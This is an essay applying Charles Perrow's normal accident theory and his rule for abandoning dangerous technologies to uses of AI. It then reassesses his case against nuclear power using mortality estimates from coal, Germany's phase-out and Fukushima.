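# Which Uses of AI Should Be Abandoned? Charles Perrow's Rule for Dangerous Technologies Applied to AI

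## Perrow's rule for which technologies to abandon

Normal accident theory, from the sociology of organisations, explains why certain technologies suffer serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale University, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984, updated 1999) that the usual engineering remedy of adding warnings and safeguards fails in such technologies, because their complexity makes failure inevitable and each new safeguard may add to that complexity. He started from the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and went on to chemical plants, aircraft, ships, dams, mines, spacecraft, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons.

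Most of the book explains accidents, but in the last chapter Perrow sorted technologies into those that society should abandon, those it should restrict, and those it should tolerate and improve. He put nuclear power and nuclear weapons in the first group. Scholars have applied his explanation of accidents to artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2018. His separate policy rule bears on whether there are uses of AI that nobody should pursue, however good the engineering, which is a question that governments and companies now face.

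Perrow drew two charts. The first shows how prone a system is to a particular kind of accident. The second, which he used to decide which technologies to abandon, compares the harm a system could do with what society would lose without it.

### System accidents

Perrow defines an accident as unintended damage that disrupts a subsystem or the system as a whole. He calls a failure that stays inside a single part or unit, such as a valve or a steam generator, an incident. A component failure accident starts with one or more failed parts and follows a sequence that the designers anticipated. A system accident is the "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures", a phrase that the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law's review, *Normal Accidents* (1985), quotes from Perrow's book. Each failure may be trivial, but they are dangerous because they combine in a way that neither the designers nor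 well-trained operators foresaw, and that nobody on the spot can understand for some critical period.

Three Mile Island was Perrow's model case, and Dick Piccard's Ohio University review of *Normal Accidents* describes it step by step. A leak of perhaps a cup of water probably produced a false signal that stopped two pumps in the secondary cooling system, which carries heat away from the reactor's own coolant. Emergency pumps started, but valves closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. Pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened, as it should, and then stuck open. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. All this happened within thirteen seconds. Coolant then escaped through the open valve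 for 140 minutes, until a third of the core's supply was gone. Meanwhile, the operators followed their standard procedure and cut back the emergency injection of water because they feared overfilling a surge tank.

Over half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (about 2001), Perrow wrote that three of the four failures had happened before and that the operators would easily have handled any one of them alone. A presidential commission named "inappropriate operator action" as the major cause. Perrow replied that one can say what the operators should have done only in hindsight, since they acted on misleading indications and did as they had been trained.

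He traced such accidents to two properties. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, hidden or incomprehensible ways. Its signs include parts that are close together but belong to different production steps, components that serve several subsystems (so that one failure disables them all), unfamiliar feedback loops, controls that interfere with each other, and processes that people know work but don't fully understand. Another sign is that operators have to rely on indirect information. At Three Mile Island, no instrument measured the level of coolant in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it. Complexity is a matter of degree, and even in the worst systems most interactions are linear, meaning planned or at least visible. Piccard puts the share of linear interactions at perhaps 90 per cent in an accident-prone system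 and 99 per cent in a safer one.

A system is tightly coupled when it lacks the time, slack or substitutes that would stop a failure in one part from spreading to others. In a tightly coupled plant the process cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method leads to the product, and there is little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers must plan every buffer and backup in advance, whereas people in a loosely coupled organisation can improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can step in if one falls ill and students can take many courses in a different order. A dam is simple enough to understand but so tightly coupled that when one component fails, others follow.

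Perrow held that system accidents are inevitable where both properties are strong. He called them "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote, in a passage extracted in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022). System accidents are a small minority of accidents. American nuclear operators were filing about 3,000 event reports a year, and Perrow estimated that a tenth of these described accidents and that perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of those accidents were system accidents, or between 15 and 30 a year. Few hurt anyone, but he was concerned about the rare one that might.

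### From the first chart to the second

The first chart has interactions on the horizontal axis, from linear to complex, and coupling on the vertical axis, from loose to tight. Nuclear plants are near the corner where complexity and tight coupling are both greatest. Perrow put aircraft, chemical plants, space missions, genetic engineering, military early warning and accidents with nuclear weapons in the same quarter of the chart. But he did not treat a place in that quarter as enough to condemn a technology. He did not call for an end to flying or to most of the chemical industry, and the Columbia reviewer remarks that he "does not advocate closing down all high tech industries" that are subject to unavoidable accidents.

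Perrow's second chart plots systems on two axes. The horizontal axis is net catastrophic potential, his rough estimate of the mass harm a system could cause through system accidents and component failure accidents combined. Component failures count because even a simple system can kill many people. A dam is easy to understand, but one failed component can make it collapse and kill the people who live below. The vertical axis is the cost of alternatives, which is what society would spend or lose to get the same benefit another way or go without it. Perrow then drew curves that divide the chart into three regions.

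| Verdict | Position on the second chart | Systems in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | High catastrophic potential, low cost of alternatives | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons |
| Restrict | Somewhat less potential for catastrophe, somewhat costlier alternatives | Some marine transport, DNA research |
| Tolerate and improve | Low catastrophic potential, or costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highway safety |

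The middle region includes systems that society can hardly do without but could make safer with considerable effort, and systems whose possible benefits justify some risk. Systems in the lowest-risk region are somewhat self-correcting, and modest efforts would improve them. Controllers had already improved air traffic control by loosening the coupling once separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible.

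Perrow ranked DNA accidents with those of nuclear plants and nuclear weapons as potentially the most catastrophic, yet he recommended restricting DNA research, not abandoning it. The difference must lie largely on the other axis, in what the research might yield and how hard it would be to do without it. For aircraft and space missions, the number of victims explains more of his recommendation. An airliner accident can kill several hundred people, most of them aboard. Perrow did not count deaths among a system's operators, and that excludes astronauts.

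Much of the case against nuclear power therefore depends on the cost of alternatives, the less developed of the two axes. Perrow thought that solar power or safe coal-fired plants could replace reactors. He conceded that the economic dislocation would be "serious" but judged that it might still be preferable to an accident that contaminated an inhabited region. The Columbia reviewer found his discussion of economic consequences "vague and superficial". Later estimates of what countries lost by forgoing nuclear power, including lives, cast considerable doubt on Perrow's judgement.

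### Counting victims

Catastrophic potential depends on who the victims are as well as how many. Perrow divided them into four classes. First-party victims are the operators, among whom he counted other workers on the site. Second-party victims use the system or are present but don't control it, such as passengers on a ship or a driver delivering to a chemical plant. Third-party victims are innocent bystanders, and fourth-party victims are fetuses and future generations. Perrow argued that from the first class to the fourth, the number of victims rises steeply, their compensation shrinks and they know less about the risks they bear. Future generations may bear much of the burden without receiving any of the benefit.

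For passengers and other second-party victims, Perrow counted more than 100 deaths as a catastrophe, and said a threshold of 200 would not change the analysis. For bystanders and the unborn, he gave no such figure and relied on orders of magnitude. Accidents with nuclear plants, nuclear weapons or engineered organisms could kill thousands or millions, while those with chemical plants and ships carrying toxic cargo would normally kill hundreds. He left out ordinary pollution because it comes from normal operation, not accidents. The Columbia reviewer thought this a serious weakness in a book so concerned with future generations. The omission also favours coal in any comparison with nuclear power.

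Perrow admitted that his placements were "impressionistic", and events soon showed how far off they could be. In December 1984, months after the book came out, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, between 4,000 and 10,000 by Perrow's own later figure. The toll from this single plant was at least ten times what he had thought normal for the whole class. In the encyclopedia entry he explained that Bhopal was not a system accident, since managers, designers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes. He added that catastrophes on this scale need an unlucky combination of wind, warning, population and quantity of gas. The American government counted 17 releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of Bhopal, but none met the remaining conditions. This is a fair explanation of why such disasters are rare, but it does not justify the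 original placement, because net catastrophic potential was supposed to cover component failures as well.

Perrow preferred rough judgement to calculation because he thought formal risk assessment makes guesses about new technologies seem more authoritative than they are, treats fifty deaths scattered across a state as equal to fifty deaths in one small town, and ignores who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Piccard adds the example of the Space Shuttle. Its managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about one in 100,000 per mission, while engineers who worked more closely with the machine put it at one in 100 or 200.

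Perrow also gave weight to public dread. He drew on surveys in which experts and lay people rated the risks of thirty activities by qualities such as how voluntary, familiar, controllable and dreaded they were. The two groups largely agreed about those qualities but disagreed about overall danger. Experts seemed to go by recorded deaths, whereas the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to later generations. Perrow regarded the public's way of judging as a distinct form of reason, which he called social and cultural rationality. He also argued that society should avoid technologies that people fear, even mistakenly, because "unreasonable fears are nevertheless real fears". The surveys support the milder claim that people may sensibly care about more than average death rates. The stronger claim is hard to accept as it stands, because it would count against any technology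 that enough people misunderstood. Neither chart has an axis for dread, and a verdict can be justified without it.

### Why better management is not enough

Instead of abandoning dangerous systems, their owners could run them better, as the nuclear industry set out to do after Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, an article that preceded the book, Perrow listed a new training programme, better equipment and a modified design, and called them "all useful, if minor, steps".

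His main argument for thinking them minor concerns control. In a tightly coupled system, failures spread fast, and a local deviation from the prescribed steps can upset everything downstream. Such a system needs centralised control, with procedures that engineers work out in advance and operators follow without discussion. In a complex system, however, failures combine in ways for which no procedure exists. Often only the people closest to the equipment can work out what is happening, so they need the freedom to act on their own judgement. A plant that is both complex and tightly coupled therefore needs both centralised and decentralised control. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for any organisation to provide both, and found that risky systems usually had too much central control. On this view, even able managers will run a nuclear plant badly, because it will have either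 too much central control or too little.

Redesigning a technology would be an alternative to abandoning it, but with drawbacks. Perrow mentioned Canadian reactors that were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The American design came from smaller, safer naval reactors, and utilities had scaled it up for economy.

Adding safety equipment can make matters worse. At the Fermi breeder reactor near Detroit, a safety committee had insisted on an extra piece of zirconium sheet metal, which did not appear on the blueprints. The flow of coolant tore it loose, it blocked a channel, and part of the core overheated and melted. This was a component failure accident that began with a safety device. Engineers who specialise in system safety accept part of this argument but reject the conclusion. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson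 point out that removing hazards or simplifying a system can also make it safer, without adding complexity.

Perrow did not expect regulators to fill the gap either. His favourite example was a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, which federal safety inspectors passed shortly after the Bhopal disaster. Nine months later the plant released a gas less toxic than the one at Bhopal, sending about 135 people to hospital. The inspectors then returned and found "an accident waiting to happen".

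### How the verdict changed

Perrow restated his rule several times, in slightly different terms each time. In the book's closing passage, which appears in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, he interpreted catastrophes as warnings to abandon some systems, redesign others, and regulate others even though regulation is imperfect. He insisted that because elites had built these systems, people could change or abandon them.

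Perrow had softened his position by about 2001, when he wrote in the encyclopedia entry that society should abandon systems with extensive catastrophic potential, scale them back sharply, or completely redesign them to make their interactions more linear and their coupling looser. Abandonment was now one of three remedies for the same group of systems, whereas in 1984 he had given each verdict its own region of the chart. He even allowed that engineers might in time make nuclear plants highly reliable, as they had done with many other systems that started out complex and tightly coupled.

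Perrow's view hardened again after the disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow (2011) concluded that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist", since no amount of human effort can make them safe. In the body of the article, he asked whether the catastrophic potential of some industrial systems is so huge that society should not allow them. Both passages consider the size of the possible catastrophe and the impossibility of ruling it out, but not the cost of alternatives. Taken literally, they would justify abandoning DNA research as readily as nuclear power, whereas the 1984 chart did not treat the two alike. The 1984 version is more useful for judging new cases because applying it requires considering what society would give up.

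### Five questions for a use of AI

For a use of AI, the two charts come down to five questions:

1. What is the system: the model alone, or the model together with what it controls?
2. How complex are its interactions?
3. How tightly coupled is it?
4. Who could die in an accident, and how many?
5. What would it cost to do without it?

Much depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Perrow drew it widely, treating nuclear power as the whole fuel cycle, from the uranium mine to the storage of waste. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) similarly treats AI safety as a property of the technical, social and institutional components together. A language model that only returns text to a reader has few ways of killing anyone by accident. If the same model controls a pump or a weapon, it is part of a different system, and the answers to the other four questions change.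 *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) describes children who used a voice assistant to order toys without their parents' knowledge. The assistant was working normally, and the problem came from its connection to a shop and a credit card.

Most modern AI scores high on complexity. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, notes that nobody can formally prove how a large neural network will behave, that testers cannot anticipate every situation it will meet, and that after an error it may be unclear whether a sensor, the training data or an attacker caused it. He adds that near misses in an opaque system may be hard to recognise, and so to learn from, a problem that nuclear engineers have in a milder form. Bianchi and his colleagues use machine translation as an example of this complexity. Older programs worked in separate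 steps, and engineers could check the output of each one. A single network now does the whole job, so engineers can no longer make those checks.

Coupling varies far more from one use to another. In automated trading, cyber operations and on the battlefield, systems act faster than a person can intervene. Maas contrasts these uses with software that advises on criminal sentences, which may be badly biased, but courts and prisons act on its output slowly enough for someone to catch a mistake. Bianchi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI models were complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change. They were writing before the wide use of AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as code, browsers or networks, so their judgement can't be used to assess how tightly coupled such agents are today.

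Perrow's measure of deaths covers only accidents. It leaves out deliberate misuse, which Maas also treats as a separate problem, and the steady harm that a system does when it works as intended, just as Perrow left out pollution. The cases that Bianchi and his colleagues collect include a British grading system that unfairly disadvantaged some students and an Indian welfare system that denied food rations to a man who then starved. Both are serious wrongs, and there may be good grounds for withdrawing such systems, but neither comes near the scale of what Perrow called a catastrophe.

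How much would be lost by abandoning a use of AI depends on what would replace it, whether a person, simpler software, or nothing. The loss includes any lives that the AI would have saved. Perrow was strict about whose losses to count. In the 1980s, American investors in genetic engineering argued that strict safety rules would let Japan take the market. He answered that the public would get the same benefits whichever country's firms sold the products, and that a lower risk of catastrophe would more than make up for the private losses. This argument works for medicines, but it is much weaker when the advantage is military, because a country cannot buy the benefit of a rival's weapon.

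"Abandon" can also mean three different things for AI, and some involve giving up much more than others. Suppose a hospital has a model that sets the dose on an infusion pump. The hospital could give up the model's authority by letting it recommend a dose and requiring a nurse to set it. It could give up the use by taking the model out of dosing altogether. Or a government could give up the technology by forbidding anyone to build such models. With reactors, the last two were nearly the same, because a power reactor has one main purpose. A general-purpose model has thousands, so abandoning one use doesn't require abandoning the others.

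Maas's paper and the one by Bianchi and his colleagues are among several that have applied Perrow's theory to AI, and neither went as far as recommending abandonment. Maas advised regulators to look for ways to reduce the coupling or opacity of AI systems, to limit their autonomy or speed outside the environments their makers intended, to encourage firms to share incident reports, and to promote a variety of architectures so that one flaw does not bring down every system at once. He warned against relying on a human in the loop, who may trust the machine out of habit and take the blame afterwards, and he appealed to the precautionary principle, under which regulators may act before the evidence of harm is complete. His limits on autonomy amount to giving up some of an AI's authority in some settings. Bianchi and his colleagues also wanted looser coupling, for instance a confirmation screen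 before a language model in a car can operate the brakes or steering, along with explainable systems and better regulation. They wrote that "Abandoning AI is not an option," because AI is too entangled with future economic development and hopes for a better future usually rest on it. These are good reasons against giving up the technology as a whole, but the paper does not consider giving up particular uses. Its summary of Perrow includes only technologies to abandon and technologies to redesign, and omits those he would restrict, such as DNA research.

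## Nuclear power and the cost of giving it up

Nuclear power was the only civilian technology that Perrow wanted society to abandon. It is also the best test of his rule, because several countries have since closed working reactors and economists have measured the results. Perrow wanted it abandoned because he thought a reactor accident could be enormous and society could get its electricity some other way at a tolerable price. Evidence since 1984 has weakened the second judgement much more than the first.

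### Perrow's case in 1984

Perrow denied that any "technological imperative" obliged people to make electricity from nuclear fission. He preferred solar power and safe coal-fired plants, which he claimed had "no catastrophic potential." He was willing to accept economic disruption, but he said little about how large it would be or how soon solar power could take over.

The industry's record seemed to count against Perrow. Kelman, in *Beyond Body Counts*, a May 1984 review of the book, remarked that cars and mines kill people every year while nuclear power had yet to kill anyone. Perrow answered that reactors differed so much in size, type and manufacturer that the industry had little experience with any one design, and that the big accidents had not had time to happen. Kelman thought that Perrow and the defenders of nuclear power disagreed much more about how likely a meltdown was than about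 how bad it would be. He was not sure that Perrow had won the argument, because more experience might make the interactions in a reactor less surprising, and engineers might find ways to uncouple the core from the parts where things go wrong.

Kelman also saw that Perrow was concerned with more than the number of dead. A meltdown could ruin communities and force people out of a large region for years, which Kelman thought would be much worse than the same carnage spread over the highways. This part of Perrow's case has held up better than his estimate of deaths. In 1984 he grouped reactors with systems whose accidents could kill thousands or millions. In *Fukushima, risk, and probability*, Perrow (2011) put the toll of a serious accident at "hundreds or even thousands" and added that it could contaminate large areas for as long as a century. He still ranked reactors as more dangerous than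 anything else people build except nuclear bombs. But Bhopal had killed thousands too, and he had been willing to tolerate chemical plants, so by 2011 reactors stood apart mostly because of the land they could make uninhabitable.

### Coal and the definition of an accident

Perrow's decision to leave out ordinary pollution matters most for coal. A coal plant has almost no catastrophic potential on his chart because its soot and gases escape during normal operation. This pollution shortens lives over a wide area and many years, and doctors cannot trace a particular death to a particular plant. Perrow could have counted these deaths on the other axis, as part of what society would lose by giving up reactors, but he discussed that loss as economic dislocation, so neither axis included them.

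In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), the NASA climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen later estimated how many people that might be. They calculated how many would have died if fossil fuels had supplied the nuclear electricity that each country generated from 1971 to 2009. For each of 441 reactors, they substituted coal if the reactor produced more than 65 per cent of its maximum possible output, and gas otherwise. Worldwide, the substitutes were about 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas. They then multiplied the electricity by death rates from a 2007 article in *The Lancet*: 28.67 deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) for coal, 2.82 for gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. These rates include deaths from accidents and air pollution across the whole fuel cycle, from extraction to waste.

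On these assumptions, nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths, including 117,000 in Germany. In the 2000s it prevented about 76,000 a year. Kharecha and Hansen calculated that nuclear power caused about 4,900 deaths over the whole period, so it prevented about 370 times as many as it caused.

The totals are rough. The coal death rate could be four times higher or lower, which gives a range for Germany of 29,000 to 470,000 deaths. Most of the rates come from European data, and coal plants in China that met the national standards caused deaths at nearly three times the average rate. Kharecha and Hansen left out non-fatal illness and the effects of climate change, either of which would strengthen the case for nuclear power. They also left out any deaths from the spread of nuclear weapons, which would weaken it.

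A more basic objection concerns the choice of coal as the substitute. After Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues published a critical comment, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*. They denied that they had assumed nuclear power was the only major option for replacing fossil fuels, or that they had picked out the worst estimates for coal. Coal is a reasonable choice for the past, because coal plants resembled reactors in size, cost and steady running, and efficient gas plants became available only in the early 1990s, after utilities had built most of the reactors. Even in the 2000s, renewable sources other than hydropower supplied only 2 per cent of the world's electricity. The choice is much more doubtful for 2010 to 2050. Kharecha and Hansen projected that nuclear power would prevent 4.4 million to 7 million deaths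 if it displaced only coal, and 420,000 to 680,000 if it displaced only gas. They called these figures upper limits, because renewables could supply much of the electricity instead.

Solar power was therefore not a real alternative in 1984. If governments had taken Perrow's advice then, their countries would have burned more coal. Most of the nuclear electricity in Kharecha and Hansen's total was generated after that date, so the extra coal would probably have killed on the order of a million people, a toll comparable to that of the worst reactor accident Perrow imagined.

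Perrow did specify *safe* coal plants. The blog post *Avoiding the Next Catastrophe* (2017) similarly argues that the gap in pollution between fossil fuels and nuclear power would shrink greatly if governments required fossil fuel plants to use the emission controls already on the market. The difference between Chinese and European death rates suggests that such controls save many lives. But even the lowest European estimate for coal, 7.15 deaths per TWh, is almost a hundred times the rate for nuclear power.

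### What happened in Germany and Japan

Economists could observe what replaced nuclear power in Germany, whereas Kharecha and Hansen had to assume a substitute. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors only months before the Fukushima accident. In 2011 it closed about half of the nuclear capacity, some 12 gigawatts.

In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis (2022), Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effect of the reactor closures. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict each plant's output from demand, fuel prices, renewable supply and grid limits. They then ran the model twice, once with the closures and once as if the reactors had kept running. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explains that the data covered 2010 to 2019 and that the results allow for the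 extra investment in renewables that accompanied the phase-out. Even with that investment, coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and they were still doing so in 2019.

The three economists put the social cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* puts the damage from Fukushima at $166 billion. By a rough calculation that treats a dollar as equal to a euro, the German closures would be worth their cost only if they prevented an accident that costly every 21 to 55 years.

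Supporters of the phase-out might answer that it was part of a larger political bargain. Opposition to nuclear power was a founding cause of Germany's Green party, and without the promise to close the reactors the country might have built fewer wind turbines and solar panels. That cannot be tested with a model of power plants, but the model does show that coal plants generated more electricity when the reactors stopped. Deschenes also concedes that the benefits of closing reactors, such as less nuclear waste, are hard to measure. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out.

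In Japan, the halt in nuclear generation after the Fukushima accident appears to have killed people by making electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that utilities burned fossil fuels instead, which raised prices. People then used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The study estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident itself. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Neidell and colleagues put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and estimated that higher prices had probably killed more people than that within four years.

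For that last step they had to extend their estimates to the whole country, and it is the weakest part of the argument. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), still includes the finding about cold weather but omits the comparison with the accident. The finding is still important, and it doesn't count any deaths from the smoke from burning more fossil fuel. But a government could prevent many of the cold-weather deaths by subsidising heating, and a country that closed its reactors over twenty years would have time to avoid a sudden jump in prices.

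### The death tolls of Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was the worst reactor accident in history. Kharecha and Hansen cite the United Nations committee on radiation, which conclusively attributed 43 deaths to radiation from the accident by 2006. Twenty-eight were plant staff and emergency workers, and 15 were among the 6,000 people diagnosed with thyroid cancer.

This figure is a minimum. If radiation causes a few thousand extra cancers among millions of people who already face some risk of cancer, nobody can identify the victims. Researchers therefore estimate such deaths with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected that radiation from the accident would eventually kill up to about 4,000 of the most exposed people. Kharecha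 and Hansen doubt that the model holds at low doses, and think their own figure of 4,900 deaths from nuclear power could be up to a hundred times too high.

They may be right, but the number to use depends on the comparison. Estimates of coal deaths are also statistical and include victims whom nobody can identify, so comparing them with only the 43 proven deaths at Chernobyl would be unfair. Comparing 4,900 with 1.84 million uses modelled estimates on both sides, and the result still strongly favours nuclear power.

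The evacuation at Fukushima killed many more people than radiation has. When Kharecha and Hansen wrote, nobody had conclusively attributed a death there to radiation, but in 2018 the Japanese government accepted that exposure had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. Projections of later cancer deaths range from the 130 that Neidell and colleagues used to the "hundreds" in *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. For the evacuation, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* gives at least 573 deaths, and the Cato brief gives 1,232. The lower figure is probably an earlier count, since officials took years to certify such deaths. Fukushima prefecture's list has passed 2,300, but it also includes deaths connected with the earthquake and tsunami.

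Deaths from an evacuation belong in Perrow's measure because the victims were bystanders who would not have had to leave their homes if the reactors had not failed. These deaths are also easier to prevent than a meltdown. Some frail patients would have lived if officials had moved fewer of them, or moved them more slowly. That is a reason to improve emergency planning, and it suggests that a future accident could kill fewer people.

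### A break-even calculation

To compare steady deaths with rare disasters, we can calculate how often a disaster would have to happen to kill as many people. Suppose a country replaces 100 TWh of nuclear electricity a year, about the output of a dozen large reactors, with coal. At roughly 25 deaths per TWh, coal would kill 2,500 people a year. Nuclear power would match that toll only if an accident killed 10,000 people every four years, and 10,000 is well above the official estimates for either Chernobyl or Fukushima.

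The round figure is slightly low. Kharecha and Hansen's average for hard coal and lignite, the dirtier brown coal, is 28.67 deaths per TWh. The table uses their rates and subtracts the about seven deaths a year that nuclear power would cause at 0.074 deaths per TWh.

| Substitute for 100 TWh a year | Deaths per TWh (range) | Extra deaths a year | Equal to one 10,000-death accident every |
|---|---|---|---|
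| Coal | 28.67 (7.15–114) | about 2,860 | 3.5 years (11 months to 14 years) |
| Gas | 2.82 (0.7–11.2) | about 275 | 36 years (9 to 160 years) |
| Wind or solar | close to nuclear power's | close to zero | no meaningful interval |

Kharecha and Hansen's figures imply that reactors generated about 66,000 TWh between 1971 and 2009. It would have taken about 190 accidents with 10,000 deaths each for them to do as much harm as coal would have done generating the same electricity, and about 18 to match gas. Only one accident in those years, Chernobyl, may have killed thousands.

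Perrow would reply that a few decades are too short to reveal the worst that can happen. This is a fair point, but it matters less if the alternative to nuclear power is coal than if it is gas. In the 2000s, nuclear power was preventing about 76,000 deaths a year, mostly by displacing coal. To cancel that benefit, a reactor accident would have to kill a million people somewhere in the world about every 13 years, and nobody believes reactors are that dangerous. If gas were the substitute, one such accident in well over a century would be enough, and the record is too short to rule that out. Someone who fears a very large accident could therefore reasonably prefer gas to nuclear power, leaving the climate aside, but would struggle to justify coal.

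The answer changes again if the alternative to nuclear power is wind or solar. Kharecha and Hansen give no death rates for these, but say that renewables generally have impacts similar to nuclear power's. If wind power caused, say, 0.05 more deaths per TWh than reactors, the difference would be five deaths a year, which a single accident killing 10,000 people every 2,000 years would offset. Almost any chance of a catastrophe would then be a good reason to prefer wind.

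However, this assumes that the turbines could not have replaced something worse. As long as a country still burns coal, it can use new wind and solar power to close either a reactor or a coal plant. If it closes the reactor, the coal plant keeps running, and the table's first row shows the resulting loss of life. Germany built a great deal of renewable power but still suffered something like this loss, because it shut reactors while its coal plants kept running.

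All of these calculations count ten thousand deaths in one place as no worse than ten thousand scattered across a continent. Perrow rejected that assumption, and many people agree with him. Two policies can have the same expected number of deaths while only one carries a risk of disaster, and it is not irrational to accept some extra deaths to avoid that risk, but there has to be a limit on how many. On Kharecha and Hansen's estimates, anyone who preferred coal to nuclear power would have to regard one death from a reactor as worse than 370 deaths from smoke.

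### Wildavsky on the risks of refusing

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more generally that people who reject a technology as too dangerous tend to count the harm it would do and forget the harm it would prevent. Rejecting it leaves older dangers in place. It can also make a society poorer, and poorer societies are usually less healthy. Wildavsky preferred learning by trial and error to requiring proof that a technology is safe before anyone may proceed with it.

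Wildavsky agreed with Perrow about reactors more than one might expect. Nichols and Wildavsky argued in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987) that safety devices in a nuclear plant often interfere with each other. American plants, for instance, protected pipes from earthquakes with snubbers, devices that anchor the pipes to the building. An inspector complained that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers". Snubbers can fail, obstruct inspections, and make pipes so rigid that ordinary heating and cooling strains them more. Filling the containment building with nitrogen keeps hydrogen from burning, but workers then need breathing apparatus to go inside, so they inspect less. The Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test for which the operators had disabled several automatic shutdown and cooling systems.

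Perrow took such cases as evidence that no amount of safety equipment would be enough. Nichols and Wildavsky drew the more modest conclusion that regulators should judge each measure by its effect on the whole plant and stop prescribing every part down to the number of turns of a screw. Perrow was suspicious of complaints about overregulation. He recalled that when the American regulator increased its inspections after some embarrassing near misses, a senator who had received large donations from the industry threatened to halve the regulator's budget, and the inspections fell again. Both sides may be right, since a regulator can demand too much hardware and still inspect too little.

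Perrow's theory implies that trial and error works only when the errors are small enough for people to survive and correct. The objection to reactors is that a single error could be too large, though so far the errors have been survivable, even at Chernobyl. Wildavsky's argument is also not enough by itself to decide a case. Refusing a technology leads to more deaths only if its replacement is more dangerous, so somebody still has to find out what the replacement would be.

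### Lost land and future generations

The best defence of Perrow relies on harms other than death. When a reactor contaminates a district, its people lose their homes, jobs, schools and neighbours all at once and may never get them back, whereas a town survives when smoke kills a few of its residents. The $166 billion in damage at Fukushima reflects some of this harm. The break-even calculation omits all of it, so it should count an accident as a good deal worse than its death toll. These harms could be enough to justify giving up nuclear power if gas or renewables replaced it. But coal kills so many more people than nuclear power that the harm to displaced people would need enormous weight to justify a switch to coal.

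Perrow's concern for people not yet born applies most clearly to nuclear waste. *Avoiding the Next Catastrophe* points out that, over thousands of years, uncontained waste could pollute far more than fossil fuels do. But fossil fuels also harm future generations by changing the climate. Kharecha and Hansen estimate that nuclear power prevented 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions between 1971 and 2009, roughly as much carbon dioxide as the United States had emitted from coal in the previous 35 years. Concern for the unborn is therefore a reason to avoid both coal and badly stored waste, and it does not favour replacing reactors with coal.

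### Old reactors and new ones

Perrow's hopes for solar power look much better now than they did in 1984, and some opponents of nuclear power make their case mainly on cost. Crooked Timber's *Save the nukes* (2019) calls wind and solar power the only realistic ways to clean up electricity. It argues that no profit-seeking company was likely to start a new nuclear plant. Developers had just abandoned two projects in Britain despite the offer of massive subsidies. But the post also objects to closing existing reactors while coal plants still run, and calls Germany, which burns lignite, the worst case.

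A person can consistently oppose building new reactors and support keeping existing ones open. The money needed to build a new reactor could instead buy wind turbines or solar panels. The owner of an existing reactor has already paid for its construction, so keeping it open is far cheaper than building another. The cost of alternatives can therefore be low for a proposed reactor and high for one that is already running.

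If reactors were simply too expensive, then people who feared nuclear power are not to blame for the deaths caused by the coal plants built instead. But cost and fear are difficult to separate. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima*, which appears on the website of an anti-nuclear group, reports that reviews of both safety and economics worsened the prospects for new reactors after 2011. Some of the expense also comes from safety rules, including those that led to the thousands of snubbers. High construction costs probably explain most of private companies' reluctance to build, but they cannot explain why Germany and Japan stopped reactors that were already working. Economists have found the clearest evidence of deaths in those two countries.

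Perrow's rule needs little change to accommodate these results. If the cost of alternatives includes deaths from the replacement, that cost is high in a country that burns coal, and existing reactors there move from the region for abandonment to the region for restriction. Perrow mistakenly compared reactors with the substitute he hoped for instead of the one utilities would have chosen. Anyone who applies the rule to AI could easily make the same mistake.

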